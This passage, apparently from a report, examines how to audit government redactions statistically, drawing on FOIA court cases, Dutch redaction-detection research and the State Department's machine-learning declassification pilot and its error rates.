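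The FBI's first index listed little more than each document's file number, subject, date and exemption. The trial judge, June Green, complained that it contained only "blanket statements" and refused to do the government's work for it. In 1980 she ordered a sample instead. FBI staff stacked the pages they had withheld completely or almost completely, in alphabetical order by subject, and pulled every hundredth page. Green read the resulting 301 pages herself. She left out pages with only partial deletions because she thought the others would give an adequate picture.

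The Meeropols' lawyer objected that a 1% sample was far too small and asked for 10% to 20%. The appeals court accepted 1%, noting that it was more than courts had approved before. Both sides argued about the percentage, but the precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of pages sampled, so 301 pages would have been almost as informative about three million pages as about 30,000.

The lawyer also objected to sampling single pages from documents that could run to more than 100. The court rejected this too. The FBI had withheld whole documents, claiming in effect that no part of them could be separated out and released, and a random page is a fair test of that claim.

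Seventy-five of the 301 pages came from files the FBI had processed in 1975, when it had little experience with FOIA. Before handing over the sample, FBI staff reread those 75 pages and concluded that 19 had been wrongly withheld even under the rules of the time. They also found pages that had become releasable only because the rules had since changed, but the appeals court did not count those as errors. The court put the error rate at 25% and called it "unacceptably high", especially since Green had found the FBI "intransigent" in 1975. The FBI had to reprocess everything it had withheld under an exemption in 1975, including the partial deletions that nobody had sampled, but its later withholdings stood.

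The court was right to look at the 1975 pages separately. Nineteen errors in the full sample of 301 pages would have been a rate of 6%, which might have seemed tolerable. The 25% rate for the 1975 pages is a rough estimate because it comes from only 75 sampled pages, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 37%. Each sampled page represented about 100 others, so the FBI had probably wrongly withheld between 1,200 and 2,750 of the 1975 pages. The true number may be higher, because the FBI found the 19 errors in its own work and had no reason to look for more.

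### Sampled documents that the agency later releases

Raymond Bonner, a journalist writing about US relations with the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, sent the State Department about 86 requests in 1984 and 1985. The Department released most of the documents it found but redacted 1,033 and withheld 743 completely. To avoid arguing over all 1,776, the two sides agreed that Bonner would pick a sample of 63 redacted documents and the Department would justify every deletion in them.

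In *Bonner v. United States Department of State* (D.C. Circuit, 1991), the Department's index covered only 44 of the 63 sample documents. The Department had released the other 19 in full after deciding that circumstances had changed. The trial judge upheld the redactions in the 44, saw nothing left to decide about the 19 and dismissed the whole case. On appeal, Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, held that this was a mistake because the 19 represented similar documents that Bonner still could not read. The trial judge had to decide whether the original redactions in the 19 had been proper when the Department made them.

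Excluding those 19 documents, the sample contained no errors. If the Department had wrongly redacted all 19, 30% of the sampled documents would have contained an error. The appeals court sent the case back without finding an error rate, but it explained in a footnote how to calculate one, by comparing the unjustified withholdings with all the withholdings in the 63 documents. If the rate proved unacceptably high, the Department would have to reprocess all 1,700-plus documents. The court cited the 25% from the Rosenberg case as too high but did not say what rate would be acceptable.

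Ginsburg also explained why a later release does not prove an earlier mistake. A cable that would have damaged relations with Manila in 1985 might be harmless two years later. If courts judged withholdings by conditions on the day of the hearing, agencies would have to process the same records repeatedly. Bonner could file a new request, but he would have to wait for the agency to reach it.

The Bonner sample was statistically much weaker than the Rosenberg one. Bonner chose the documents himself, presumably picking those that looked most important or most doubtful, and nobody can calculate a margin of error for a hand-picked sample. All 63 documents were partly redacted, yet the result was also meant to apply to the 743 that were fully withheld. The appeals court accepted this because both sides had agreed that the sample was representative.

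### Designing an audit of redactions

An agency can estimate its wrongful-withholding rate without waiting for a lawsuit by having other people recheck a random sample of the passages it withheld. Proposals to require this already exist. The two court cases suggest some rules for doing it well.

To draw a sample, the agency first needs a list of every redaction it made in a given period, including documents it withheld completely. It must then keep every item in the sample, as *Bonner* requires. Otherwise staff could release the embarrassing passages, drop them from the sample, and report no errors in the rest. The auditors should apply all of the law as it stood on the date of the original decision, including whether release would cause foreseeable harm.

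The auditors should not know what the first reviewer decided. If they see only withheld passages, they will know the decision in every case. The agency can avoid this by mixing in passages that it released and showing every passage in a clean copy of its original page. The order in the chicken antitrust case similarly mixed documents from three groups. Including released passages also lets the agency estimate how much it released that it should have withheld.

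It also helps to stratify the sample, which means drawing separately from each exemption. Suppose an agency made 100,000 redactions and samples 300 under each of three exemptions:

| Exemption claimed | Passages withheld | Passages sampled | Errors in the sample | Estimated errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy | 80,000 | 300 | 6 (2%) | 1,600 |
| Investigative techniques | 15,000 | 300 | 45 (15%) | 2,250 |
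| Deliberative process | 5,000 | 300 | 90 (30%) | 1,500 |
| Total | 100,000 | 900 | 141 | 5,350 |

The overall wrongful-withholding rate is about 5.4%, give or take 1.4 percentage points, when each group is weighted by its real size. Dividing the 141 errors by the 900 sampled passages would give 15.7%, which is far too high because the sample overrepresents deliberative passages.

A simple random sample of 900 passages would have estimated the overall rate reasonably well, but only about 45 of them would have been deliberative. The margin of error for that group would have been 13 points instead of 5. Requesters would probably most like to read the deliberative passages, and an overall rate of 5.4% would not show how often the agency gets them wrong.

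Passages from the same document are not independent, so a sample that takes several from each document is less informative than its size suggests. If a reviewer wrongly decides that an official's name is private, the same mistake may appear 40 times in one email chain. Statisticians adjust for this with a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of passages taken from each document and *r* measures how alike they are. With ten passages per document and an *r* of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so 300 passages give about as much information as 107 independent ones. Taking one passage from each document avoids the problem but takes more work, because the auditor has to read a new document for every passage.

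### How many passages an audit needs

If auditors check 300 withheld passages and find no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. As in the elusion tests, this is because a sample of that size would contain no errors only about 5% of the time if the true rate were 1%. Dividing three by the sample size approximates this upper limit when no errors are found. In the Rosenberg case, Green's sample for the agencies other than the FBI was 60 pages. Finding no errors in a sample of that size would rule out only rates above about 5%.

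Even the result from 300 passages leaves room for many mistakes. An agency with 100,000 redactions could still have wrongly withheld almost 1,000 passages.

Detecting a change takes a much larger sample. Suppose an agency's wrongful-withholding rate was 10% before it adopted a redaction model and 13% afterwards. The number of passages it needs from each period is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

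where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the change, which statisticians call 80% power. With rates of 0.10 and 0.13, *n* is about 1,770.

An agency that checked 300 passages from each period would have about a 21% chance of detecting the increase. It would most likely report that the model had made no significant difference, even though the model was causing 3,000 additional wrongful withholdings for every 100,000 redactions. Larger increases are much easier to detect. About 200 passages per period are enough to tell a 10% rate from a 20% rate, and in the Rosenberg case 75 pages were enough to reveal a rate of about 25%.

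Slow changes are the hardest to detect. If the rate rises by one percentage point each quarter, an agency that compares each quarter only with the previous one would need about 14,700 passages from each to detect the rise from 10% to 11%. It should compare every quarter with a fixed baseline from before it adopted the model. After three quarters, the rate is three points above the baseline, and 1,770 passages per period are enough to detect the difference.

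### Why appeals and lawsuits are a poor substitute

Officials and judges already review redactions when a requester appeals or sues. Counting how often they overturn the first decision would be much cheaper than commissioning new reviews. But few requesters appeal, and those who do have to choose what to contest without seeing the withheld text.

People who appeal probably differ from those who don't. A newspaper with a lawyer can contest the redaction of a single paragraph, while someone who wants a relative's immigration file may not know that an appeal is possible. The redactions differ too, because a blacked-out page in the middle of a controversial decision attracts attention that a missing sentence in a routine email usually does not.

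These choices can make the share of appeals that succeed higher or lower than the true error rate, and can keep that share steady while the true error rate rises. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 redactions and 10,000 of them are wrong. Requesters contest 5% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones, or 500 and 1,800. If every appeal reaches the correct result, about 22% succeed, more than twice the true error rate of 10%. The agency then adopts a model that wrongly withholds another 3,000 passages, which look so ordinary that nobody contests them. The true error rate rises to about 13%, but the same 22% of appeals succeed.

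Agencies can also release disputed text before anyone rules on it, as the State Department did with Bonner's 19 documents. A count of agencies' court defeats would miss those cases.

A determined requester can sometimes find missing records. According to the D.C. Circuit, the Meeropols' lawyers followed up references in the pages they had received, and the FBI then produced 12 more main files and several smaller ones with 3,575 releasable pages. Other pages seldom contain such references to a redacted sentence. Studying appeals can still show which kinds of redaction go wrong, but not how often.

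### When auditors disagree

A larger sample reduces error from chance, but not error from auditors judging the same passage differently. Reviewers in lawsuits often disagree about whether a document is relevant, and deciding whether disclosure would harm an agency's deliberations is probably harder.

Suppose 2% of withheld passages were wrongly withheld, and auditors catch 80% of those but also object to 5% of the properly withheld ones. They will report a rate of 6.5%, and most of the passages they flag will have been properly withheld. If the true rate were 10%, they would report 12.5%. An agency could correct for this if it knew how often the auditors were wrong, but nobody has a perfect set of answers to check them against.

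The practical remedy is to have two auditors review every passage separately and to publish how often they agree. Suppose they review 500 redacted passages, and one auditor objects to 50 redactions, the other objects to 60, and 30 of these are the same. Both auditors consider 6% of the redactions wrong, and at least one objects to 16%. The margin of error from sampling is less than 4 points either way, so the auditors' disagreement adds more uncertainty than the sampling does. A third person can settle the disputed passages, but the agency should still report the full range, because a single figure would look more certain than it is.

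Disagreement causes less error when an agency compares two sets of redactions than when it estimates the rate for one. If the same auditors review both sets without knowing which is which, their strictness affects both results similarly. Disagreement still makes the difference look somewhat smaller than it is. In the example above, a true gap of eight points, between 2% and 10%, appears as a gap of six.

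### Testing a model by random assignment

If an agency's error rate rises after it adopts a model, the cause may be something else that changed that year, such as losing experienced staff or receiving more requests for sensitive files. Comparing offices that use the model with offices that don't has a similar problem, because the offices with the worst backlogs may be the first to adopt it.

The agency can solve this by randomly assigning requests as they arrive, half to reviewers who see the model's suggestions and half to reviewers who work without them. With enough requests, the two groups will be alike in difficulty and subject, so any consistent difference in the results must come from the use of the model. Auditors then check samples from both groups without knowing which group a passage came from.

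The lottery should apply to whole requests instead of single passages, because a reviewer who sees the model black out a name on page 2 will probably black it out on page 3 with or without a suggestion. Passages from the same request tend to resemble each other, so the audit also has to be larger. With ten passages per request and the same design effect of 2.8, detecting a rise from 10% to 13% would take about 4,960 passages in each group, from roughly 500 requests. A large agency could manage that, but many small ones could not.

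The agency also needs to count redactions, because the wrongful-withholding rate can stay the same while the number of wrongful redactions rises. Suppose reviewers working alone withhold 800 passages, 80 of them wrongly, while reviewers using the model withhold 1,100 passages from an equal number of similar pages, 110 of them wrongly. The rate is 10% in both groups, but the second group has wrongly withheld over a third more passages. It may also have mistakenly released less exempt material, and the agency would have to decide whether that justified the additional wrongful redactions. The number of wrongful redactions per 1,000 pages shows the increase more clearly than the rate does.

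A small addition to the experiment would measure automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking. The agency can also run the model on the unassisted requests but hide its suggestions from reviewers. Auditors then compare how often each group withheld passages that the model wrongly marked as exempt. If reviewers who saw the suggestions withheld 60% of these passages and the other reviewers withheld 20%, the suggestions caused most of the first group's errors.

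If an agency gives the model to every reviewer at once, it subjects every requester to an untested change and has no group of reviewers working without the model to show whether the change did harm. An agency might object to a trial because it shouldn't experiment on members of the public, but that objection applies to a full rollout too.

### Counting redactions from outside

All of these audits depend on someone who can read the hidden text. Researchers in the Netherlands have tried to find out how much can be learned without that access. Dutch ministries publish many of the records they release on request, often as scans that contain only an image of each page, so the researchers had to develop software that recognizes redactions by their appearance.

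*Detection of Redacted Text in Legal Documents* (van Heusden, de Ruijter and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version. The software detects the visible words and paints them white, removes stray marks, and then traces the outlines of the remaining shapes. It discards shapes that are tiny or taller than they are wide, since these are usually specks, pictures or logos, and treats the rest as redactions.

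The University of Amsterdam team tested this on 170 pages of decision letters. The program found 72% of the redactions, and 82% of the shapes it marked were redactions. Light gray boxes caused the most trouble. Dutch officials often print the number of the legal provision inside the box, and the program sometimes mistook the whole box for ordinary text and erased it. White boxes with a thin black border were also difficult. Van Heusden and colleagues mention that one redaction tool offers this style because black bars have a bad reputation.

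*Redacted text detection using neural image segmentation methods* (van Heusden, Meijer and Marx, 2025) replaces the rules with neural networks that learn from examples. The dataset contains 948 pages on which people outlined more than 11,000 redactions by hand, and 516 pages without redactions. The researchers trained the networks on 70% of the pages and tested them on the rest. The best network, Mask R-CNN, first proposes areas of the page that might contain a redaction, then classifies each area and traces its exact shape. A detection counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the hand-drawn outline.

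On pages with at least one redaction, Mask R-CNN had 94% recall and 96% precision. When the researchers included pages without redactions, which are common in real releases, recall fell to 92% and precision to 90%. On the 155 test pages without redactions, Mask R-CNN made 52 false detections, often because of highlighted text or text in tables, while the older program made 1,127. Another network, Mask2Former, made only two but missed more of the real redactions.

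A language model can do a rougher version of this job. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) includes a prompt for checking whether each page of a police report already contains redactions. The model has to count black boxes and unnatural white gaps as redactions and ignore smudges and hole punches. It answers only yes or no for each page, so it could find redacted pages but not measure how much text is missing.

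Automatic detection makes it possible to compare whole governments. Zuijderwijk, Beerepoot and colleagues (2026), in *Shadows of Transparency*, studied 15,277 Dutch request files with about 2.6 million pages. Using measurements based on the 2023 method, they found that redactions covered an average of about 4% of the text area from 2018 to 2023, with no clear rise or fall. The Ministry of Economic Affairs reached about 9% in 2020, while Finance and Justice stayed below the average.

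These figures are approximate, and some of the 4% is probably table cells and page footers that the older program mistook for redactions. In the 2025 test, that program found 90% of black boxes but only 44% of bordered ones, so a ministry that switched from black to bordered boxes might appear to have halved its number of redactions even if it withheld just as much. The measured area would change less, because many of the misses occurred when the program merged neighboring boxes into one.

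Even a perfect detector would not show whether a redaction was justified. Two ministries might each redact 4% of their text, one to protect the names and addresses of private citizens and the other to hide advice that the law requires it to release. When Zuijderwijk and colleagues showed their results to six experts, including journalists and civil servants, some linked the high rates to the sensitive subjects that certain ministries handle. They may be right, but nobody can confirm it without reading the redacted text.

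The total redacted area can also stay the same while the errors get worse. If a new model leaves more private names visible and blacks out more policy advice, the two changes may cancel out. Documents that an agency withholds completely do not appear in its published files, so an agency could reduce its measured redaction by withholding whole documents instead of parts of them.

Researchers can also look for signs of over-redaction in the legal grounds that officials cite. Zuijderwijk and colleagues searched the released files for a broad Dutch exemption that protects the "proper functioning of the State". It made up about 4% to 5% of all grounds cited, but more than 15% at the Ministry of Health in 2023. Several of the experts considered frequent use of this exemption a possible sign of overuse, but found frequent use of the privacy exemption unremarkable. An auditor with access to the hidden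 text could start with a random sample of the passages withheld on that ground in the Health Ministry's 2023 files.

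## The US State Department's declassification model

The US State Department compared a model's decisions with those of its own reviewers on 78,023 classified cables from 1997. Cables are formal messages between Washington and its embassies. Unlike the Dutch researchers, who could count redactions but not read the text under them, the department could read the cables in full. It published the results, including how often its reviewers disagreed with the model's decisions to withhold.

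### The annual review and the pilot

Under Executive Order 13526, classified records of lasting historical value lose their classification after 25 years unless the agency finds a reason to protect them for longer. Officials call a protected record "exempt", but the test for this status differs from the tests for the nine FOIA exemptions. FOIA's Exemption 1 does cover properly classified information, so requesters cannot obtain a cable that remains classified.

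Jeffery Charlston, who ran the department's review program, described the problem in Perspectives on History (2023), a magazine for historians. His staff had to review more than 100,000 cables a year, and the number would pass 650,000 by 2030. Email would be worse, since the department's chief data scientist put the number of classified emails for 2018 alone at 12 million.

Reviewers had been opening these cables one at a time and declassifying nearly all of them. Eric Stein, the official who proposed the pilot, put the share at 98% to 99% in a presentation with two colleagues, transcribed in the Office of Government Information Services' *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023). He asked why the department spent so much labor on records it almost always released.

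The pilot ran from October 2022 to January 2023. Five data scientists trained a model on decisions that reviewers had made in 2020 and 2021 about cables from 1995 and 1996. They then tested it on the 1997 cables, which people had reviewed separately in 2022. The first attempts matched the reviewers' decisions only 50% to 60% of the time, partly because of faults in how the archive had stored the data.

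The finished model scores each cable from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means the cable resembles those that reviewers declassified, and a score near 1 means it resembles those they exempted. In the 1997 test, the model marked cables scoring below 0.01 for declassification and those above 0.90 as exempt, and the rest went to a human reviewer.

Federal News Network reported that the tool cost about $400,000 to develop and train. It can score a year's cables in 20 to 30 minutes, while the manual review took all year.

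### What 97% to 99% agreement means

The State Department told the Justice Department in its 2023 FOIA report that the model agreed with human reviewers 97% to 99% of the time. That figure does not distinguish between withholding cables that reviewers would release and releasing cables that they would withhold. If 10 of 100 cables were exempt and the model disagreed with reviewers about three, agreement would be 97% in either case. If the model withheld three cables that reviewers would have released, it would withhold 13 in total, 3 of them (23%) wrongly. If it instead released three exempt cables, it would withhold seven, all correctly.

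In the 1997 test, reviewers had exempted only about 35 of every 1,000 cables. If a model withheld all of those and another 30 by mistake, its decisions would still match the reviewers' on 97% of cables, but 46% of the cables it withheld would be mistakes.

Slides in the State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023) give the actual counts for 1997:

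| Model's decision | Cables | Reviewers disagreed | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify | 48,707 | 346 | 0.71% |
| Exempt | 883 | 164 | 18.57% |
| None (left to people) | 28,433 | | |
| Total | 78,023 | | |

Reviewers agreed with 98.97% of the model's decisions, but they would have released almost one in five of the cables it marked exempt. Charlston wrote that the model was "overprotective" by design, because people would check every decision to keep a cable secret.

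Declassifying all 78,023 cables unread would have matched the reviewers' decisions 96.53% of the time, almost as often as the model did. A fairer comparison covers only the 49,590 cables that the model decided, because it left the difficult ones to people. Declassifying all of those would have matched the reviewers 97.85% of the time, with 1,065 wrongful releases. The model cut wrongful releases to 346 but wrongly withheld 164 cables.

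The gain of 1.1 percentage points in accuracy understates this improvement. The model helped mainly by picking out a large number of cables that almost certainly needed no protection. It was less effective at finding secrets. Reviewers had exempted about 2,700 of the 1997 cables, and the model confidently identified 719 of them, or 27%, and left about 1,640 for people to find.

### Caution inherited from past reviewers

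All of these error rates are measured against the human decisions. Stein told the committee that his team had "assumed that our human reviews from 1995 and 1996 were perfect", and he acknowledged the risk.

Reviewers' shared habits can damage a model more than their occasional mistakes. If a tired reviewer occasionally exempts a harmless cable, those cables will have little in common, and with more than 300,000 cables for training and testing, the mistakes will for the most part have little effect on what the model learns. But reviewers might routinely exempt any cable that quotes a foreign official in confidence, even when the official has since published a memoir about the same conversation. The model will learn that pattern as readily as a correct rule. If the people who review the test cables have the same habit, the resulting wrongful withholdings will be scored as correct.

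In the 1997 figures, reviewers and the model agreed on 719 exemptions. If reviewers had been too cautious about a fifth of these, 144 more cables would have been wrongly withheld. The wrongful-withholding rate would be 35% instead of 19%, but the model's agreement with reviewers would still be 98.97%.

The reference labels also contained errors that made the model look worse than it was. David Kirby, who managed the department's electronic archive, said that when reviewers went back to cables on which the model and the earlier reviewer disagreed, they sided with the model in many cases. He suggested that the model's error rate might be lower than that of human reviewers.

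He may be right, but he gave no count, and rereading only the disagreements cannot settle the question. That review can correct only mistakes that the model did not copy, because the copied ones are among the agreements, which nobody had a reason to reopen. Rereading all 719 agreed exemptions would have taken a small fraction of the time that the pilot saved.

Three months earlier, the National Security Archive, a research group that requests many government records, had asked whether the model learned from first decisions or from decisions that had survived an appeal (*Questions for the State Dept. After News it Launched a Pilot Program*, 2023). It noted that agencies release more information in about a third of appeals, and that an independent interagency panel overrules their declassification decisions 70% of the time. Those rates cover only contested records, but they show that first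 decisions are a doubtful standard of correctness.

When a group member asked about the department's newer FOIA pilot, Stein said that it had not yet used contested records for training but called doing so a great idea. Training on these records would probably help, but a model trained only on appeals would learn mostly about the kinds of records that people choose to contest.

### The 1998 cables and after

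In 2023 the department used the model for its actual review of 121,536 cables from 1998. The model marked 72,891 for declassification and 1,427 as exempt, leaving 47,218 to people. Reviewers then checked all 1,427 exemptions and a sample of the declassifications. The data scientists retrained the model on the results and ran it again, and reviewers checked a second batch. Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, report how often the reviewers agreed:

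| | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Model's declassifications | 99.9% of 1,587 | 99.5% of 2,037 |
| Model's exemptions | 86.9% of 1,427 | 58.1% of 405 |

In the second check, reviewers disagreed with about 170 of the 405 exemptions. The data scientists had expected 85% agreement, and a sample of 405 is large enough to rule out chance. Stehle and colleagues attribute the result to a misinterpretation of the declassification guidance, which they resolved by "reinforcing policy with the reviewers". This suggests that the reviewers had been too willing to release cables and that the model had applied the guidance correctly, which is possible, but correcting reviewers will raise agreement whether or not they were wrong. An outsider would need to see some of the 170 cables to know whether the reviewers had made a mistake.

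Retraining also raised the share of cables that the model decided from 61% to 92%. By the end, the department had accepted the model's decision on 80% of the cables, almost always to declassify, and people had decided the other 20%. The department declassified its own information in 98% of the cables, but other agencies could still object to the release of theirs.

People checked every exemption, which is a strong safeguard against over-withholding. But the model sorts the cables before reviewers first see them, so a reviewer who opens an exempt cable already knows what the model recommended. The checks took little work because the model exempted only about 1% of cables. An agency that redacts names on most pages of its FOIA releases would save much less time if people had to reconsider every redaction.

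By June 2024, the model had reviewed 450,000 cables and reduced the volume people had to read by 80%, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The department was testing the approach on memos and other files, and was still designing a dashboard to monitor the model's performance. The presentation claims more consistent decisions but gives no error rate for these cables, and neither does the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar year 2024* (2025), which repeats the total. According to the Office of the Historian's *Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation* (2024), department officials were planning in December 2024 to use AI to speed up declassification for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary history of US diplomacy.

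### The threshold as a disclosure policy

Where an agency should set its threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a passage is exempt, c_leak the cost of releasing an exempt passage, and c_over the cost of withholding a releasable one. Releasing the passage has an expected cost of *p* × c_leak. Withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_over. Withholding is the better choice when

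(1 − *p*) × c_over < *p* × c_leak

which rearranges to

*p* > c_over / (c_over + c_leak)

If a leak and a needless redaction are equally bad, the threshold for withholding a passage is a 50% chance that it is sensitive. If a leak is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, and the agency withholds passages that are up to 95% likely to be releasable.

The effect on a whole collection can be large. In a hypothetical collection of 100,000 passages, 80,000 each have a 1% chance of being exempt, 10,000 have a 10% chance, 5,000 have a 40% chance and 5,000 have a 95% chance.

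| Weight of a leak | Threshold | Passages withheld | Wrongly withheld | Exempt passages released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as over-withholding | 50% | 5,000 | 250 (5%) | 3,800 |
| 4 times as heavy | 20% | 10,000 | 3,250 (33%) | 1,800 |
| 19 times as heavy | 5% | 20,000 | 12,250 (61%) | 800 |

Moving from the first row to the last quadruples the amount of withheld text. An official could do this by changing one number in the software, without Congress amending the law or the agency publishing a regulation. Each redaction would still cite the same exemption. Requesters would receive more heavily redacted records, but they could easily attribute this to more sensitive requests.

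In June 2026, the department loosened one of its rules through a written memo. *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (2026) lets other agencies release certain State Department information from 2006 or earlier without asking first. The memo is dated, carries an official's name, and includes a warning that it is more expansive than previous waivers, so anyone who objects to the change can cite it. By contrast, a new threshold would leave no such document unless someone chose to write one.

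Weighting leaks heavily is sometimes reasonable. Exposing an informant could get someone killed, while withholding a harmless cable may delay a historian by a few months. That weight is much harder to defend for an old policy memo whose release would embarrass an official, so an agency should not use one threshold for every exemption. An official who considers only the consequences for the agency, and not for the public, will set c_over close to zero, so the formula will give a threshold close to zero.

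At the committee meeting, Jason Baron, the former National Archives litigator, asked what would happen if the model released a classified document that became the *Washington Post*'s story of the day. Stein asked in return whether the department should release nothing. Another member observed that the model leaned toward protecting information and asked what error rates the department would accept. Stein described the safeguards but did not name a rate.

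The department's method has a third option, sending the cable to a person. If a human review costs *r* and always reaches the right answer, automatic release makes sense when *p* is below *r* / c_leak, and automatic withholding when 1 − *p* is below *r* / c_over. The thresholds of 0.01 and 0.90 would then imply that a leak costs as much as 100 reviews and a wrongful withholding as much as 10, so the department would be treating a leak as ten times worse. Stehle and colleagues write that the team instead chose the thresholds with a test error rate of 1% in mind, but any pair of thresholds implies such a ratio, even if no one has discussed it.

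These formulas work only if the scores are true probabilities, and the high scores in the 1997 test were not. If they had been, at least 90% of the 883 cables with scores above 0.90, or about 795, would have been exempt, but reviewers had exempted 719. The low scores were more accurate, since 0.71% of the cables below 0.01 were exempt, within the 1% that the scores implied. An agency that sets a threshold without checking whether its scores are true probabilities may apply a different policy from the one it intended.

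### Predicting secrecy in the cables of the 1970s

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar effort by historians and computer scientists several years before the pilot. They used 981,083 declassified State Department cables from 1973 to 1978. Their models predicted how each cable's drafter had classified it, not whether it still needed protection 25 years later. The models used each cable's message text, subject line, keywords, sender, recipient, responsible office and topic tags. The final system combined seven algorithms and gave more weight to the more reliable ones.

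The cables carried one of four labels: Unclassified, Limited Official Use, Confidential or Secret. The results depended heavily on where the researchers drew the line:

| Cables treated as sensitive | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except Unclassified | 87% | 90% | 89% |
| Confidential and Secret, leaving out Limited Official Use | 93% | 92% | 93% |
| Secret only | 97% | 62% | 80% |

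In the best-known result, shown in the first row, the system found 90% of the sensitive cables with under 11% false positives. That 11% is the share of flagged cables that were unclassified. The system flagged 19% of all the unclassified cables, or about 70,000, so 81% of them were not flagged, rather than the 89% a reader might infer from the false-positive figure.

The last row has the highest accuracy and the lowest recall. Only 6% of the cables were Secret, so a system that never predicted "Secret" would have been right 94% of the time. The actual system was 97% accurate but missed 38% of the Secret cables, and a fifth of the cables it flagged were not labeled Secret. That share is close to the 19% disagreement on exemptions in the department's own test, although the two systems were predicting different things.

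Souza and colleagues found that hundreds of the highest-scoring cables labeled unclassified in the database had the wrong label. The text of one, a report on Japanese sensitivity about US inspections of a nuclear facility, showed that it had been Confidential. Others had been sent unclassified, but experts with security clearances thought that they would have been highly sensitive at the time. One of these described what a confidential informant had said about the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son.

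The same method could in principle find over-classified records by looking for cables marked Secret that resemble unclassified ones. The study reports many cases of over-classification, but most of the examples it describes in detail are of under-classification. One Secret cable from Egypt confirms a week's hotel reservation for a Mr. Young and a Dr. Nilson. If the two men were on a sensitive mission, the booking might have revealed it, so even this seemingly ridiculous classification could have been justified. A model could not determine that from the cable's text.

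A model of this kind can find over-classification only when it is inconsistent. If one embassy marks hotel bookings Secret and the others do not, the model will flag that embassy's bookings as unusual. It will flag nothing if every embassy marks them Secret, because it will have learned to predict that label. Souza and colleagues point out that the consistency of the training data limits how accurate any model can be. They called for double-blind tests of how often officials agree with one another, and wrote that they had not yet seen a controlled experiment on the question.

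Auditors could still use the method by first rereading the withheld records with the lowest scores, where they would probably find more mistakes per hour than in a random sample. Columbia University's History Lab (2025), which grew out of this research, lists spotting unnecessarily secret documents among its aims and cites 93% accuracy in predicting classification. That matches the 2016 result that excluded Limited Official Use cables, the category the researchers found hardest to distinguish.

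Newer language models have not solved this problem. In September 2025, Gelbard and Hamilton, in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, tested several on declassified documents at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The best model identified just over 70% of the Top Secret documents. Gelbard and Hamilton cautioned that their dataset was small and the human labels were uncertain.

### From cables to email

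Souza and colleagues considered cables a reasonable guide to email because both have a sender, recipient, date and subject. The officials who ran the pilot were less confident. Cables have standard headers, topic tags and captions, and Kirby called them a great place to start because they are so structured. Emails have no official topic tags, and their attachments can contain almost anything. Stein expected the model to start breaking down on an email with two or three kinds of attachment.

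Another obstacle is the shortage of labeled emails for training. The department had several years of reviewed cables to train on, but agencies wrote few classified emails in the 1990s, so reviewers have made far fewer 25-year decisions about them. People would first have to label a large sample of emails, and a model trained on cables could not replace that work. The cable model could suggest labels, but the people checking them might miss its errors, and the new model would then learn those errors.

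The pilot model also had trouble identifying cables that contained other agencies' information, because there were too few examples to learn from. The department must refer such cables to those agencies. Stein worried that a model for email might refer records to other agencies merely because of an address in the "to" or "from" line. Each needless referral delays a release, and none of the department's tests count a record waiting at another agency as wrongly withheld.

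Extending the model from declassification to FOIA would be a bigger step than extending it from cables to email. Redactions are rare in the cable review, so the model mostly makes one decision about a whole document. FOIA reviewers must choose which sentences to remove and on what grounds. Stein said in 2023 that the technology could handle names and email addresses but was not ready for decisions that depend on foreseeable harm. He understood the public's fear that a model would apply Exemption 5 to everything "and nothing will ever come out again". The department's FOIA pilots therefore dealt with finding records and matching similar requests.

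### The Kennedy files

In 2025, intelligence officials used AI to screen records about the assassinations of President John F. Kennedy and Senator Robert F. Kennedy. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told an Amazon conference that June that AI tools had helped the government release tens of thousands of documents far more quickly than when people had to read every page (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *DNI Transcript at AWS Summit*, 2025). The tools looked for, among other things, details that might be sensitive for living family members. Gabbard did not say which tools the officials had used, how much text they had withheld or whether anyone had measured the errors, so her account is not evidence that the screening was accurate.

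### The outside committee

Unlike most government records, the State Department's cables are subject to a review that comes close to an independent audit of over-withholding. The U.S. Code requires an advisory committee of outside experts to review a random sample of the department's records that remain classified after 30 years. If the secretary of state denies the committee access to any of these records, the secretary must describe them and justify the decision in writing.

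On April 30, 2025, the department's White House liaison dismissed the committee's members by email, The Spokesman-Review reported. The American Historical Association, which had a representative on the committee, protested that a body with no members could not carry out its legal duties. The department then canceled the meetings planned for September and December 2025, according to PRIA's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025). The 1998 cables, the first the department reviewed with the model, reach the 30-year mark in 2028.

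## Experiments on whether models can apply exemptions

For more than a decade, researchers have tested whether models can apply the exemptions in access laws. These decisions are often more detailed than the State Department's yes-or-no decisions about cables.

Social Security numbers follow a fixed pattern, but whether to redact personal details can depend on who the person is. *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020), a University of Glasgow study, gives the example of a salary, which may be public for a director but is usually private for an ordinary employee. Two sentences that differ only in the name can therefore require opposite decisions.

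Most of the US experiments concern the deliberative process privilege, which depends even more on context, including whether the document stayed inside the government.

### Two lawyers, 447 paragraphs

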